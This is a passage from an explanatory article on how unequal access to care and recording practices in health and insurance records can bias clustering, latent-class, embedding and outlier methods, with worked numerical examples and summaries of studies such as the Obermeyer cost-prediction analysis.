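# Bias and Fairness Risks in Automated Pattern Discovery from Health and Insurance Records

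## Health and insurance records and how patterns are found in them

Pattern discovery in health data uses algorithms to find groups, recurring sequences or outliers that nobody specified in advance. Hospitals use it to split a broad diagnosis into subtypes, insurers to pick out unusual bills, and researchers to learn which illnesses tend to occur together. Most of this is unsupervised learning, in which the algorithm receives records without labelled correct answers and returns whatever structure its measure of similarity produces.

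Health and insurance records are by-products of treating patients and billing for care, so they show who received care as well as who was ill. A group that an algorithm finds in them may reflect differences in illness or in care received. If a hospital or insurer then bases decisions on that group, people who had less care to begin with can end up with even less.

### What the records contain

An electronic health record (EHR) is a care provider's digital file on a patient. Doctors, nurses and laboratories add to it. According to *An open-source framework for end-to-end analysis of electronic health record data* (Heumos, Ehmele and colleagues, 2024), it includes demographics, laboratory results, vital signs, diagnoses, medications, X-rays and written notes. Providers use it mainly for care, but also for billing. The FDA's *Real-World Data* (2024), guidance from the US drug regulator, warns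 that an EHR covers only what happens inside one system or network. Care the patient gets elsewhere may be missing from the record, and what staff write down depends on local habits and on how the hospital has set up its software.

An insurance claim is a bill that a provider's billing staff or a pharmacy produces for an insurer, with codes for the diagnosis, the service and the price. The FDA notes that two coders may classify the same illness differently, and a claim can change for some time after submission while the insurer settles it.

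Medicare, the US public insurance that enrols over 98% of people aged 65 and over, shows what claims leave out. Its files give dates of admission, diagnoses and procedures, according to ResDAC's *Strengths and Limitations of CMS Administrative Data in Research* (2021), a guide for researchers who use them. They do not include blood pressure readings, results of common tests or cancer stage, and the prescription file has no diagnoses at all. ResDAC's rule of thumb is that a field is more reliable if it affects payment. The files follow a patient from one provider to the next, which an electronic health record often does not. But a condition has to be diagnosed before it can appear in them, and doctors often miss hypertension, depression and diabetes, so claims are a poor record of the care people need, even though they are a good record of the care people receive.

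### One patient, two rows

A hypothetical patient is a 58-year-old woman with asthma and private insurance. In January and April she sees her family doctor, who prescribes a reliever inhaler each time. She collects only the first inhaler. A blood test in April gives a count of 0.31 thousand per microlitre for eosinophils, white blood cells that increase in allergic inflammation. In July, away from home, she has an asthma attack and goes to the emergency department of another hospital group. In October she pays cash for a flu vaccination at a supermarket. Nobody ever orders a test for immunoglobulin E, an antibody linked to allergy.

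| Column | Row from her doctor's EHR | Row from her insurer's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 58 | 58 |
| Doctor's visits for asthma | 2 | 2 |
| Emergency visits for asthma | 0 | 1 |
| Reliever inhalers | 2 (prescribed) | 1 (dispensed) |
| Eosinophil count | 0.31 | blank |
| Immunoglobulin E | blank | blank |
| Flu vaccinations | 0 | 0 |

Both rows describe the same year, and neither is right. The zero for emergency visits in the EHR means only that her doctor's system has no record of one.

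Thousands of such rows form the matrix on which most methods work, with a row for each patient (or each visit) and a column for each measurement. An analyst has to decide how to handle the blanks. *Phenotype clustering in health care*, a review for clinicians, recommends filling in values that are missing at random. The review finds no consensus on values that are missing because no doctor saw a reason to test; one option is to add a column that marks the blank.

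The analyst also has to put the columns on a common scale. Mayer, Lactaoen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Phenotype Discovery in Electronic Health Records through Prior Knowledge-Guided Unsupervised Learning*, studied 44,642 adults with asthma at Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia. If two patients differ by ten years in age and by 0.31 in eosinophil count, the squared differences in raw units are 100 and about 0.1, so an algorithm that compares raw rows is in effect sorting people by age. Dividing each column by its standard deviation in the Penn data (17.48 years for age and 0.37 for eosinophil count) changes the squared differences to 0.33 and 0.70, so the eosinophil count now counts for more than age.

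### Clustering

Clustering divides records into groups so that those within a group are similar by a chosen measure. The best-known method is k-means. The analyst picks a number of groups, k, and the algorithm picks k patients at random as starting centres. It assigns every patient to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the patients assigned to it, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. What it tries to minimise is

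$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \sum_{i \in C_j} \lVert x_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

where x_i is the row for patient i, C_j is the set of patients in group j, and μ_j is the average row of that group. In words: choose the groups so that patients lie as close as possible to their own group's average, adding up the squared distances over everybody. Because the sum runs over everybody, fifty unusual patients among ten thousand have little influence on where the centres go, unless they lie very far out. The formula cannot choose k either, since the best total never gets worse when another group is allowed. Analysts settle k by trial and error.

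Heumos and colleagues used a related method, which links each patient to the most similar others and then divides the resulting network into communities. They applied it to 277 intensive-care admissions of children and teenagers in China diagnosed only with "unspecified pneumonia" and found four groups. They then tested statistically what distinguished the groups and named them sepsis-like (28 admissions), severe with co-infection (74), mild (78) and viral (97). The sepsis-like group had a death rate of 43%, which suggests that the groups reflect real differences between patients. But some of the distinguishing features were doctors' decisions, such as prescribing antibiotics, which 80% of the "mild" group and 41% of the "viral" group received.

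The same idea can group diseases instead of patients. *Uncovering Multimorbidity Patterns Through a Novel Randomized Clustering Algorithm* (2026) builds clusters of three to eight diseases from "lift", the ratio of how often two diseases occur together to how often they would by chance. The user sets a minimum number of cases in which both diseases occur. A high minimum makes the lift values more reliable but excludes rare combinations.

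### Latent classes, topics and prior knowledge

A latent class model starts from an assumption about how the data arose: each patient belongs to one of a few unseen classes, and each class has its own typical values. The probability of a patient's row x is then

$$P(x) = \sum_{d} P(D=d) \prod_{j} P(x_j \mid D=d)$$

where D is the unseen class and x_j the value in column j. Fitting the model yields the size of each class, its typical values and, for each patient, a probability of membership.

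Taking the product relies on a strong assumption that the columns are independent within each class. This is false in real records, where people who visit doctors more often collect more codes of every sort. A model of this form can account for that by making "people with many codes" a class.

Topic models allow a patient to belong partly to several groups. They come from text analysis, and when applied to health records they treat each patient as a document and the medical codes as its words. A topic is a set of probabilities over codes, and each patient is a mixture of topics. For example, a patient might be 70% a topic heavy in diabetes and kidney codes and 30% a topic about back pain.

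Semi-supervised learning adds outside knowledge to unlabelled data, usually in the form of a few labelled cases, such as two hundred charts classified by a specialist. Mayer and colleagues had no labels because the subtype they studied, asthma driven by "type 2" inflammation, lacks an agreed definition. Instead, they put outside knowledge into the model's starting assumptions, or priors. They call the method fully unsupervised because no patient carries a label, but it is semi-supervised in the broader sense that counts prior knowledge. Guidelines treat an eosinophil count of 0.15 or more as a sign of the subtype. The researchers supposed that about 80% of patients who meet that threshold have the subtype and about 70% of those below it do not, which implies that the test should catch 75% of patients with the subtype and correctly rule out 76% of those without it. They set the model's prior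 for eosinophils around those figures, did something similar for allergy codes and skin tests, and left the remaining columns nearly unconstrained.

The model gave most patients a probability near 0 or 1 of belonging to the class, and put 36.3% of all patients in it. Members had more allergy codes than other patients, as intended. They also had more asthma visits (4.1 a year, compared with 1.8) and far fewer gaps in their tests, although nobody had steered the model towards either. Average eosinophil counts differed much less, at 0.22 and 0.18. Mayer and colleagues interpreted the class as "uncontrolled" type 2 asthma, which is plausible, since patients with badly controlled asthma do see doctors more.

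A comparison with a simple clinical rule gives some reason to doubt the model's classifications. The rule could not classify 6,572 patients because they had no allergy code and lacked the tests that might have shown whether they had the subtype. The model classified 89.5% of them as not having it. The model treats a missing test as evidence, so it tends to classify untested patients as not having the subtype.

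### Embeddings

Newer models keep the order of events, which a row of yearly totals loses. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which age and sex come first, followed by the visits in order, each as a string of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. The model, a transformer like those behind chatbots, treats each code as a word. In the most common form of training, the model predicts the next code, or everything that happens at the next visit. No labels are necessary because the answers are already in the record.

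In the process, the model computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the patient. Patients with similar histories and prospects have embeddings that are close together. An analyst can then run k-means on the embeddings instead of the original rows. *Transcending the Annotation Bottleneck* (2026) describes using embeddings to sort patients into new subtypes. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes the rapid growth in scale from BEHRT, with the histories of 1.6 million patients, to MOTOR, with 55 million.

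The drawback is that the columns no longer have names, so nobody can point to the one for age or for emergency visits. The next event in a record is also the next piece of recorded care, so two patients can be placed close together because they are ill in the same way or because the health system handles them in the same way. Good prediction scores do not show which is the reason. Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale* that codes for a chronic disease recur visit after visit, so a model can score well by repeating old codes without predicting any new illness.

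### Outlier detection

Outlier detection looks for records that do not fit any group. A simple version measures how far each record lies from its nearest neighbours or the nearest cluster centre, then ranks the records by that distance. Density-based methods such as DBSCAN form clusters only where records are close together and treat the remaining records as outliers. An insurer might create one record per clinic, containing its bills per day, average price and share of expensive codes, and send investigators to the clinics ranked as most unusual.

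The score measures rarity. A clinic that treats an uncommon disease can score as high as one that reports fake visits, and only an investigation can tell them apart.

### How much is automatic in 2026

Software has automated the calculations for decades. In daily practice, language-model agents now also find the right codes, write the queries, run the analysis, and draft the report.

*ClinQueryAgent* (Boyle, Dranfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets staff search patient records in plain English. It has been used by 128 staff from 15 practices of Britain's National Health Service in Nottinghamshire, which cover 148,319 patients. The agent turns a request into a short logical statement, such as "Diabetes 2 AND Semaglutide", which a clinician can check. It has no access to the patient data. Because the user has to name the group, the system performs retrieval rather than pattern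 discovery.

The drug company Bayer uses a more ambitious agent on claims and EHRs. Ziletti, D'Ambrosi and colleagues (2026) report in *ASCENT* that 36 users made 13,002 calls in ten weeks of summer 2026. They also tested it on 156 questions about US hospital records, each with a known trap. A fixed program avoided the trap half the time, and the best agent avoided it 83% of the time. In real projects, the mistakes that mattered were hard to notice because the query still ran and returned a believable number. It had counted bills instead of hospital stays, or treated an unrecorded diagnosis as evidence that the patient didn't have the condition. They say that routine descriptive questions are largely automated, while research-level work still needs an expert.

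*Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that went from a research topic to a finished report within hours, with people reviewing the drafts. Its tasks were predictions with known outcomes, but pattern discovery needs the same routine steps. The agent deletes any column that is more than half blank, which in the Penn asthma data would remove both immunoglobulin E and lung function. The finished reports often lacked subgroup analyses, which could have shown differences between groups of patients.

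Agents that propose the patterns themselves are more recent. In *LLM-Augmented Computational Phenotyping of Long Covid*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the histories of participants in a US research cohort and suggest what to look at next, while people revised the hypotheses. This produced three groups among 13,511 participants. "Protected" participants never crossed the symptom score threshold of 12, "Responders" went from above it to below, and "Refractory" participants stayed above it. Wang and colleagues cite the large gap in peak symptom scores as evidence that the groups are distinct, but that gap was almost inevitable because the symptom score defined the groups.

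AutoDiscovery, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), got further with an oncologist's help. Majumder, Linak and colleagues ran it on public research data from 1,097 breast cancer patients and reported the results in *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*. The system tested 100 hypotheses it had generated, at about 19 cents each, and none was clinically useful. An oncologist then spent about four hours commenting on the 26 distinct hypotheses that the data had supported. A second run of 500 hypotheses produced a surprising claim about immune activity in one type of tumour, which held up in a second cohort and was supported by tissue samples. In August 2026 Ai2 (2026) announced that a cancer institute in Seattle was installing the system to run on the institute's protected clinical data.

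### Why there is usually no correct answer

A readmission model's errors can be counted by checking whether each patient came back, but there is no comparable check for a discovered group. K-means returns k groups even from pure noise, and *Phenotype clustering in health care* describes this as a weakness of every clustering method.

Researchers check the groups indirectly, by looking for the same ones in a second dataset or asking whether they make clinical sense. Replication rules out a fluke of one sample, but the groups may still reflect shared habits in how patients are tested. For example, two hospitals that both skip the same test for the same sort of patient will both show the same "subtype". *Uncovering Multimorbidity Patterns Through a Novel Randomized Clustering Algorithm* suggests using medical language models to check whether the literature supports an association. This should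 work for associations that have already been studied, but the purpose of pattern discovery is to find new ones.

In the asthma study, the clinical rule classified 62.4% of patients as positive, and the model did the same for fewer than half of those patients. A chart review could not settle which was right, because there is no agreed definition of the disease.

### Difference, error and unfair use

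In the long COVID study, non-Hispanic Black participants made up 17% of the "Protected" group and 8% of the "Refractory" group. The published comparison cannot show whether symptoms persisted less often among Black participants in the cohort or were under-recorded. The score depends on the symptoms people report, so if members of one group report the same fatigue less readily, or drop out when they are most ill, their scores will be too low.

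Neither of these is an unfair use until someone bases a decision on it. Suppose a clinic reserves its specialist appointments for "Refractory" patients. If the low share of Black patients in that group came from under-reporting, the clinic is turning away people who are just as ill, even though race is not part of its rule. Accurate data alone do not prevent unfair use. An insurer could correctly learn that one group of patients has an illness that costs more, and design its cover so that they go elsewhere.

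Equal representation across classes proves little about bias. In the asthma study, Black patients made up 34.9% of the type 2 class and 34.3% of everyone else, but the same figures could appear if the disease were more common among Black patients and doctors tested them less.

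## How unequal access to care shapes the records

For an illness to appear in an insurance claim, six things usually have to happen. The person seeks care, a provider sees them, someone orders a test, a doctor makes a diagnosis, someone enters a code for it, and the code goes out on a bill. An EHR needs only the first five. If s₁ is the share of ill people who pass the first step, s₂ the share of those who also pass the second, and so on, then

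$$P(\text{in the claims} \mid \text{ill}) = s_1 \times s_2 \times s_3 \times s_4 \times s_5 \times s_6$$

Small differences between groups compound over the steps from illness to an insurance claim. Suppose there are six steps, and 90% of the ill people in one group pass each step, compared with 80% in another. The claims will then include 53% of the ill people in the first group and 26% in the second. If the disease is equally common in both groups, it will appear about twice as common in the first.

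### From illness to code

People who need care may not seek it. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) cites research that links contact with the health system to education, insurance, distance from a hospital and the ability to travel. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) notes that undocumented immigrants may stay away because they fear deportation. Someone who never goes to a doctor has no row in the data, so no method for filling in missing values can help.

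Where patients get care also affects what their records show. *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* (Gianfrancesco and Goldstein, 2021) compares a community clinic with a large academic hospital in the same area. The two see different patients, so their records can give different rates for the same disease. Some providers had no electronic health records (EHRs). Chen and colleagues cite evidence that uninsured Black and Hispanic patients were less likely than privately insured White patients to have a primary care provider with an EHR. That gap has probably narrowed, since close to 90% of US office practices had an EHR by the time of Gianfrancesco and Goldstein's review.

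Doctors decide which tests to order partly from guidelines, which depend on who took part in the research. Researchers have studied heart disease mostly in men, skin cancer mostly in people with lighter skin and autism mostly in males. A doctor who follows the resulting advice may not order a heart test for a woman who needs one, and her record will then lack a result that a man's would include.

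Doctors' expectations also affect what they look for. If a doctor thinks a disease is unlikely in a certain group and so doesn't check for it, the records will seem to prove the doctor right. Jeanselme and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

A diagnosis then needs a code. According to Gianfrancesco and Goldstein, diagnosis codes tend to have high specificity and low sensitivity, so a code is good evidence that a patient has a disease, but a missing code is weak evidence that the patient doesn't. But doctors sometimes enter the code for a disease they are only trying to rule out, and in one study of allergic drug reactions, only 46% of the patients identified by the codes had actually had one. Adding a program that read the doctors' notes raised this to 86%.

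Researchers who want to find everyone with a disease have to decide which codes are enough, and their choice can leave out people with poor access to care. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity*, tried three definitions of type 2 diabetes on records from OneFlorida+, a research network based in Florida. The first required a diabetes code from a hospital stay, or from two outpatient visits within 18 months. The second required a code and a prescription for a diabetes drug within 90 days, and the third a code and a high blood sugar test within 90 days. Of the 34,130 patients who met at least one definition, only 802 met all three. Hispanic patients made up 16.3% of those who met the prescription definition and 11.6% of those who met the test definition. People with poor access are less likely to have the second visit, prescription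 or test that these definitions require.

How an insurer pays can affect how completely staff enter billing codes. Some providers may also exaggerate diagnoses to earn more, although the one study Gianfrancesco and Goldstein cite on this found no sign of exaggeration in EHRs. Claims data don't include care for people while they are uninsured.

### Checking records against what patients report

Measuring these losses requires a second source of information on the same people. In All of Us, a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health, volunteers answer surveys about their health and their access to care, and many also share their EHR. Zink, Luan and Chen (2024), in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, studied 134,513 participants with both survey answers and EHR data.

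More than half of participants had struggled to get care in the previous year. Of all participants, 42.9% had trouble affording care and 34.6% had delayed it, with some doing both. Their reasons included having to pay out of pocket, nervousness and being unable to take time off work. The researchers labelled these two groups "cost-constrained" and "delayed" care, and everyone else "standard" care. People in the first two groups were more likely to be young, female, Black or Hispanic, and they reported more illness. After adjustment for age, participants with standard care had lower rates of 14 of the 15 most common conditions.

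For each of 37 conditions, Zink and colleagues calculated the share of people who reported having the condition but had no record of it in the EHR. For 29 of the conditions, this share was significantly higher among people with cost-constrained or delayed care than among people with standard care. It was 47% compared with 41% for hypertension, and 64% compared with 60% for depression.

Even among people who had no trouble getting care, 41% of those who reported hypertension had no record of it in the EHR, perhaps partly because the data came only from clinics and hospitals that take part in the programme. Poor access adds a few percentage points to this gap. People with poor access were missing more diagnoses on average (2.0, compared with 1.7), but they also had more illnesses that could go unrecorded. When the researchers controlled for the condition and for whether the participant had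 reported it, poor access lowered the chance of finding it in the EHR by only 1%. The reduction was 2% when they used only the previous year of records, as many prediction models do.

Small gaps in the inputs can still produce larger gaps in the results. Zink and colleagues built a model to predict who would get a first diagnosis of type 2 diabetes within two years, using 52,046 participants with no such diagnosis in their EHR. The model's overall ability to rank people by risk did not differ significantly between those with standard, cost-constrained and delayed care. But a clinic has to choose a score above which it acts, and at the researchers' cutoff the model caught 66.4% of new cases in the standard-care group, 58.2% in the cost-constrained group and 57.0% in the delayed-care group. It also raised slightly fewer false alarms in the last two groups. Both differences would be expected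 if thin records lead to low scores, because a sick person with few recorded tests and diagnoses looks much like a healthy one.

These percentages are less certain than they appear. The published margins of error are under one percentage point, but only 0.6% of the sample got a new diagnosis, about 310 people across three groups. With about a hundred cases per group, chance alone could shift the share caught by eight to ten points, about as much as the gap.

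The researchers then tried two remedies. Adding data on who had standard care to the model made little difference. Adding participants' self-reported conditions raised the share of cases caught in the cost-constrained group from 58.2% to 69.4% and closed most of the gap between the groups. Part of this gain may have come from existing cases that were missing from the records, because the researchers excluded people who had diabetes in their EHR but not people who said they already had it.

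Self-reports are also an imperfect standard. Patients may not know the medical name for their condition, which may explain why aortic aneurysms appeared more often in the EHR than in the survey. Drug use disorder showed the same pattern, perhaps because patients prefer not to mention a stigmatised condition. A larger problem is that most people learn that they have hypertension or diabetes from a doctor. Those who put off care are more likely to have an illness that appears in neither the survey nor the EHR, so the true gap may be wider than the one Zink and colleagues measured. Their diabetes model is also affected, because it counts undiagnosed diabetes as no diabetes. A clinic that wanted to use the same remedy would also have to survey its patients, and most clinics don't collect this kind of information.

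### More visits, more diagnoses

People who see doctors often tend to collect more diagnoses than equally ill people who go less often, which epidemiologists call informed presence. Being in the records is usually a sign of illness, but also of good access to care.

This can create patterns out of nothing. Suppose that a doctor has a 30% chance of recording a given condition at each visit. The chance that it is on file after v visits is

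$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^{v}$$

which gives 30% after one visit and 83% after five. Now take two unrelated conditions, each of which affects 20% of people, and let half the population visit once a year and the other half five times. Among the frequent visitors, 16.6% have the first condition on file, the same share have the second, and 2.8% have both. Among the others the figures are 6%, 6% and 0.4%. Averaged over everyone, 11.3% have each condition on file, so chance would put both on file for 1.28% of people. The actual figure is 1.56%. That is a lift of 1.22, and an analyst who looks for diseases that occur together would find a link between two that have nothing to do with each other.

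Chen and colleagues cite a large study of laboratory tests in which features of the care process, such as when a doctor ordered a test, predicted three-year survival better than the patients' physiological measurements did. Doctors order tests when they are worried, so these features are useful for prediction within one hospital. But they are a problem for pattern discovery, because the algorithm may group patients by how worried their doctors were.

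Some researchers respond by keeping only patients with plenty of data. Huang and colleagues warn that this skews the sample toward older people and women, and excludes many people whose records are complete but short because they rarely needed a doctor.

### Care split between providers

Because an EHR misses care at unlinked providers, researchers try to measure how much of a patient's care it does capture. They call this share data continuity and calculate it by comparing the EHR with insurance claims. Huang and colleagues used this score:

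$$\text{MPEC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{outpatient visits in EHR}}{\text{outpatient visits in claims}} + \frac{\text{hospital stays in EHR}}{\text{hospital stays in claims}}\right)$$

The formula divides by zero for anyone who had no hospital stay. *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a revised version that counts only the kinds of visit the patient actually had. If the emergency visit counts as an outpatient visit, the woman with asthma in the earlier example had three outpatient visits in her claims and two in her doctor's EHR, so she would score 67%.

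Lee and colleagues tested how much continuity is enough by comparing records of 30 chronic conditions and 12 common drugs in the EHR alone with those in the EHR and claims together. The two versions agreed closely on all 42 when the score was about 30% or more. The asthma patient's record meets that standard even though it lacks her asthma attack. The threshold describes averages over many patients, but an algorithm that looks for unusual histories may depend on the missing event.

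Black and Hispanic patients had less scattered records than White patients in Huang and colleagues' data, contrary to what one might expect. Among the 24,043 patients who met the first definition of diabetes, 39.1% of Hispanic and 34.5% of Black patients had high continuity (a score of at least 20%), compared with 19.5% of White patients. Insurance explains part of this difference. About 70% of the Black and Hispanic patients had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, compared with 38% of the White patients, and continuity was much higher in Medicaid than in Medicare. But the pattern was similar within Medicaid alone, where 50% of Hispanic, 42% of Black and 33% of White patients had high continuity.

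A likely reason is that people with few options go to the same place each time. Continuity measures how much of the care a person received is in the EHR, so care they needed but never got does not lower the score. Someone who can afford only one visit a year, and goes to the hospital that keeps the record, scores 100%. A researcher who finds high continuity therefore hasn't ruled out poor access.

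Most hospitals have no claims to compare with their records, so Lee and colleagues trained a model to predict from the EHR alone which patients have high continuity. At first, it missed high-continuity patients more often when they were Hispanic than when they were White. Researchers who used it to choose their sample would therefore have wrongly excluded Hispanic patients more often. A correction substantially reduced the difference, and the model also performed well on a separate set of records from Louisiana.

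### Filling in the blanks

The simplest form of imputation, or filling in missing values, is to enter the average of the recorded values. An analyst concerned about differences between groups may instead use the average for the patient's own group. Jeanselme and colleagues prove that this seemingly fairer method can make things worse, and that an analyst cannot tell from the data alone which method is better.

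In a made-up example, a hospital has 900 patients from group A and 100 from group B. All the patients in group A have had a blood sugar test, with an average result of 6.0. Only 50 of those in group B have had the test, with an average of 7.0. The average over everyone tested is 6.05. The analyst has to decide what value to enter for the 50 patients without a test.

| Why the 50 had no test | Their true average | Error using everyone's average (6.05) | Error using group B's average (7.0) |
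|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors tested only those who looked ill | 6.0 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| The laboratory lost half the samples at random | 7.0 | 0.95 | 0 |

The analyst's data are identical in both rows. Only someone who knows how the hospital decides whom to test can choose well.

Few researchers seem to examine how their handling of missing data affects their results. In a review that Jeanselme and colleagues cite, 65% of papers on machine learning in medicine mentioned missing data, but fewer than 10% stated what they assumed about it and 24% examined how their choice of method affected the results. In simulations and tests on MIMIC-III, a widely used set of intensive care records from Boston, Jeanselme and colleagues found that no method consistently reduced the differences between groups. Two methods with similar overall accuracy could have opposite effects, one favouring a marginalised group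 and the other harming it.

They measured this on predictions. In clustering, giving all 50 untested patients the same value also makes them identical in that column, which draws them together. With enough such columns, they may form their own cluster with nothing in common except that nobody tested them. An easy precaution is to run the analysis under several methods and check which patients change groups.

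### Cost as a stand-in for need

The best-known case of unequal access distorting an algorithm involves predictions of healthcare costs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial product that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind were applied to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm was supervised, meaning it learned to predict a known outcome. It used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not race, to predict the patient's costs the following year.

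The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile.

The algorithm treated Black and White patients about equally in forecasting cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the score where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, an accurate forecast of cost understated how ill Black patients were. They had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis.

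Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two reasons why the Black patients cost less even though everyone had insurance. Poverty makes it harder to reach a doctor, because of transport, work and childcare. Race can also matter directly, through discrimination or distrust. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

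The researchers counted chronic conditions using diagnoses in the EHR, which are subject to all the losses described above. If doctors were missing more illness in Black patients, the real gap was larger. The researchers also compared test results, which depend less on a doctor's judgement. By this measure, Black patients were also sicker at equal scores, with higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

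The study's most quoted result, that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers repeatedly replaced a White patient just above the selection cutoff with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the two were equally ill. No hospital could do quite that in practice, so their experiment with new algorithms trained on the hospital's own data is a more realistic guide. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The second algorithm was somewhat worse at forecasting spending, as the patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%.

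Doctors had the final say over many of the enrolments, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had drawn patients at random from each score level.

Obermeyer's team later worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicts several measures of health need instead of cost, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*. Obermeyer told TIME that they had worked with some of the companies that build such algorithms and "undid a lot of that bias", but in 2019 cost prediction was the norm across the industry, among non-profit hospitals and government agencies as well as businesses. *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a June 2026 podcast episode from the US health policy organisation KFF, features Obermeyer discussing how far the industry has come since the study.

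Developers can repair this kind of bias in a supervised algorithm by changing what it predicts. Clustering has no prediction target, but its input data often include cost and visit counts, which have a similar effect. In Obermeyer and colleagues' sample, Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients (1.9 compared with 1.2) and fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year compared with 4.9). K-means run on spending and outpatient visits would group Black patients with White patients who use the same amount of care but are healthier. If a hospital then labeled that group "low need", it would underestimate the Black patients' needs, as the algorithm in the 2019 study did.

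## How clustering can turn differences in care into patient types

If most of the columns in the clustered data are counts of visits, tests and prescriptions, the groups will mostly differ in how much care people received, even if the analyst was looking for kinds of illness.

### Four patients

A made-up clinic has four patients. Two are sick and two are well, and in each pair one has good access to care and the other has poor access. The data contain one clinical column for a blood test and three columns for utilization, meaning how much care a patient used. For simplicity, utilization depends only on access. After standardization, every value is 1 or −1.

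| Patient | Blood test | Visits | Tests ordered | Prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sick, good access | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: sick, poor access | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| C: well, good access | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D: well, poor access | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

K-means with two clusters searches for the division with the lowest sum of squared distances to the group averages. If the groups follow access, with A and C in one and B and D in the other, the members of each group have identical utilization and differ by 2 on the blood test. Each patient is then 1 away from the group's average, and the total is 4. If the groups follow illness, with A and B in one and C and D in the other, the members of each group have the same blood test result but differ by 2 on all three utilization columns. Each patient then contributes 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the total is 12. Every other way of forming two groups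 also gives a total above 10, so the division by access has the lowest total by a wide margin.

K-means can miss the best division if it starts in the wrong place. If the two starting centres are a sick and a well patient with the same access, the algorithm settles on the division by illness, because every patient is already closer to their own group's average than to the other group's. Two of the six possible starting pairs do this. Analysts usually guard against this by running k-means from many starting points and keeping the division with the lowest total, which in this case guarantees groups based on access.

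### Columns, weights and the number of clusters

The groups depend on which kind of column the analyst includes more of. With p clinical columns and u utilization columns that behave like those in the table, dividing the patients by access leaves a sum of squares of 4p, and dividing them by illness leaves 4u. Adding a fourth count that follows access, such as referrals, would therefore strengthen the division by access without adding any information about illness. In real records, sick people also use more care, so the two divisions overlap and neither is as clear as in this example.

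Scaling matters just as much. If the analyst multiplies the blood test by a weight w, the division by access leaves 4w² and the division by illness still leaves 12. The preferred division changes from access to illness once w exceeds the square root of 3, or about 1.73. An analyst who decides that a blood test should count twice as much as a visit will therefore find a sick type and a well type in the same four rows. Standardization gives every column the same weight, so three counts of nearly the same thing together get three times the weight of the blood test, even though the procedure looks neutral.

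Adding clusters helps some patients before others. With three clusters, k-means keeps one of the access groups together and splits the other into sick and well. In the table, splitting either group lowers the total by the same amount. But suppose doctors record illness less fully in patients with poor access, so that B and D differ by only 1 on the blood test. Splitting the patients with good access would then lower the total by 2, compared with only 0.5 for those with poor access. The analyst would get a sick type and a well type for patients with good access, but a single "low use" type that mixes sick and well patients with poor access.

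### Why small groups disappear

K-means can miss even a clearly distinct group, because a few unusual patients have little weight in the sum of squares. Suppose 9,900 patients have test results that follow a bell curve, and another 100 with a rare form of the disease have results five standard deviations above the average. The two groups barely overlap. Giving the 100 their own cluster lowers the sum of squares by about 2,500. Splitting the 9,900 down the middle and leaving the 100 with the upper half lowers it by about 7,000, so k-means with two clusters will divide the majority and hide the rare form. The 100 would have to be about nine standard deviations away to get their own cluster.

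This tendency to produce clusters of similar size is called the uniform effect. According to *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024), it also affects most variants of k-means, including "fuzzy" versions that let a patient belong partly to several clusters. *Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023), a paper on speech recognition, describes how the centre of a small cluster gradually moves into the area covered by the large one.

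A simpler remedy is to ask for more clusters than the analyst expects to need, rather than change the objective as the fairness-constrained methods in a later section do. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) illustrates this with one large group and two small ones. K-means with the correct number of clusters, three, assigned part of the large group to the small ones. With six clusters, it found both small groups and split the large one into four. But an analyst who doesn't already know the groups has to work out which of the six clusters are real groups and which are parts of a larger one.

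In *Unsupervised characterization of 100,272 EHR patients identifies high-risk groups*, Xian, Smoller and colleagues (2026) faced this choice with patients from eMERGE, a US research network. Their statistical criteria favoured 15 or 30 clusters. But with 15, all the cancer cases fell into one cluster of 9,543 patients. With 70, the researchers found seven groups, each with a different mix of cancers. They chose 70, even though those clusters were slightly less stable when they repeated the analysis on resampled data. They could tell that 15 was too few because different types of cancer are already known, but nobody would know to look for an undiscovered subtype that mostly affects a small group of patients.

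### Spine patients divided by insurance

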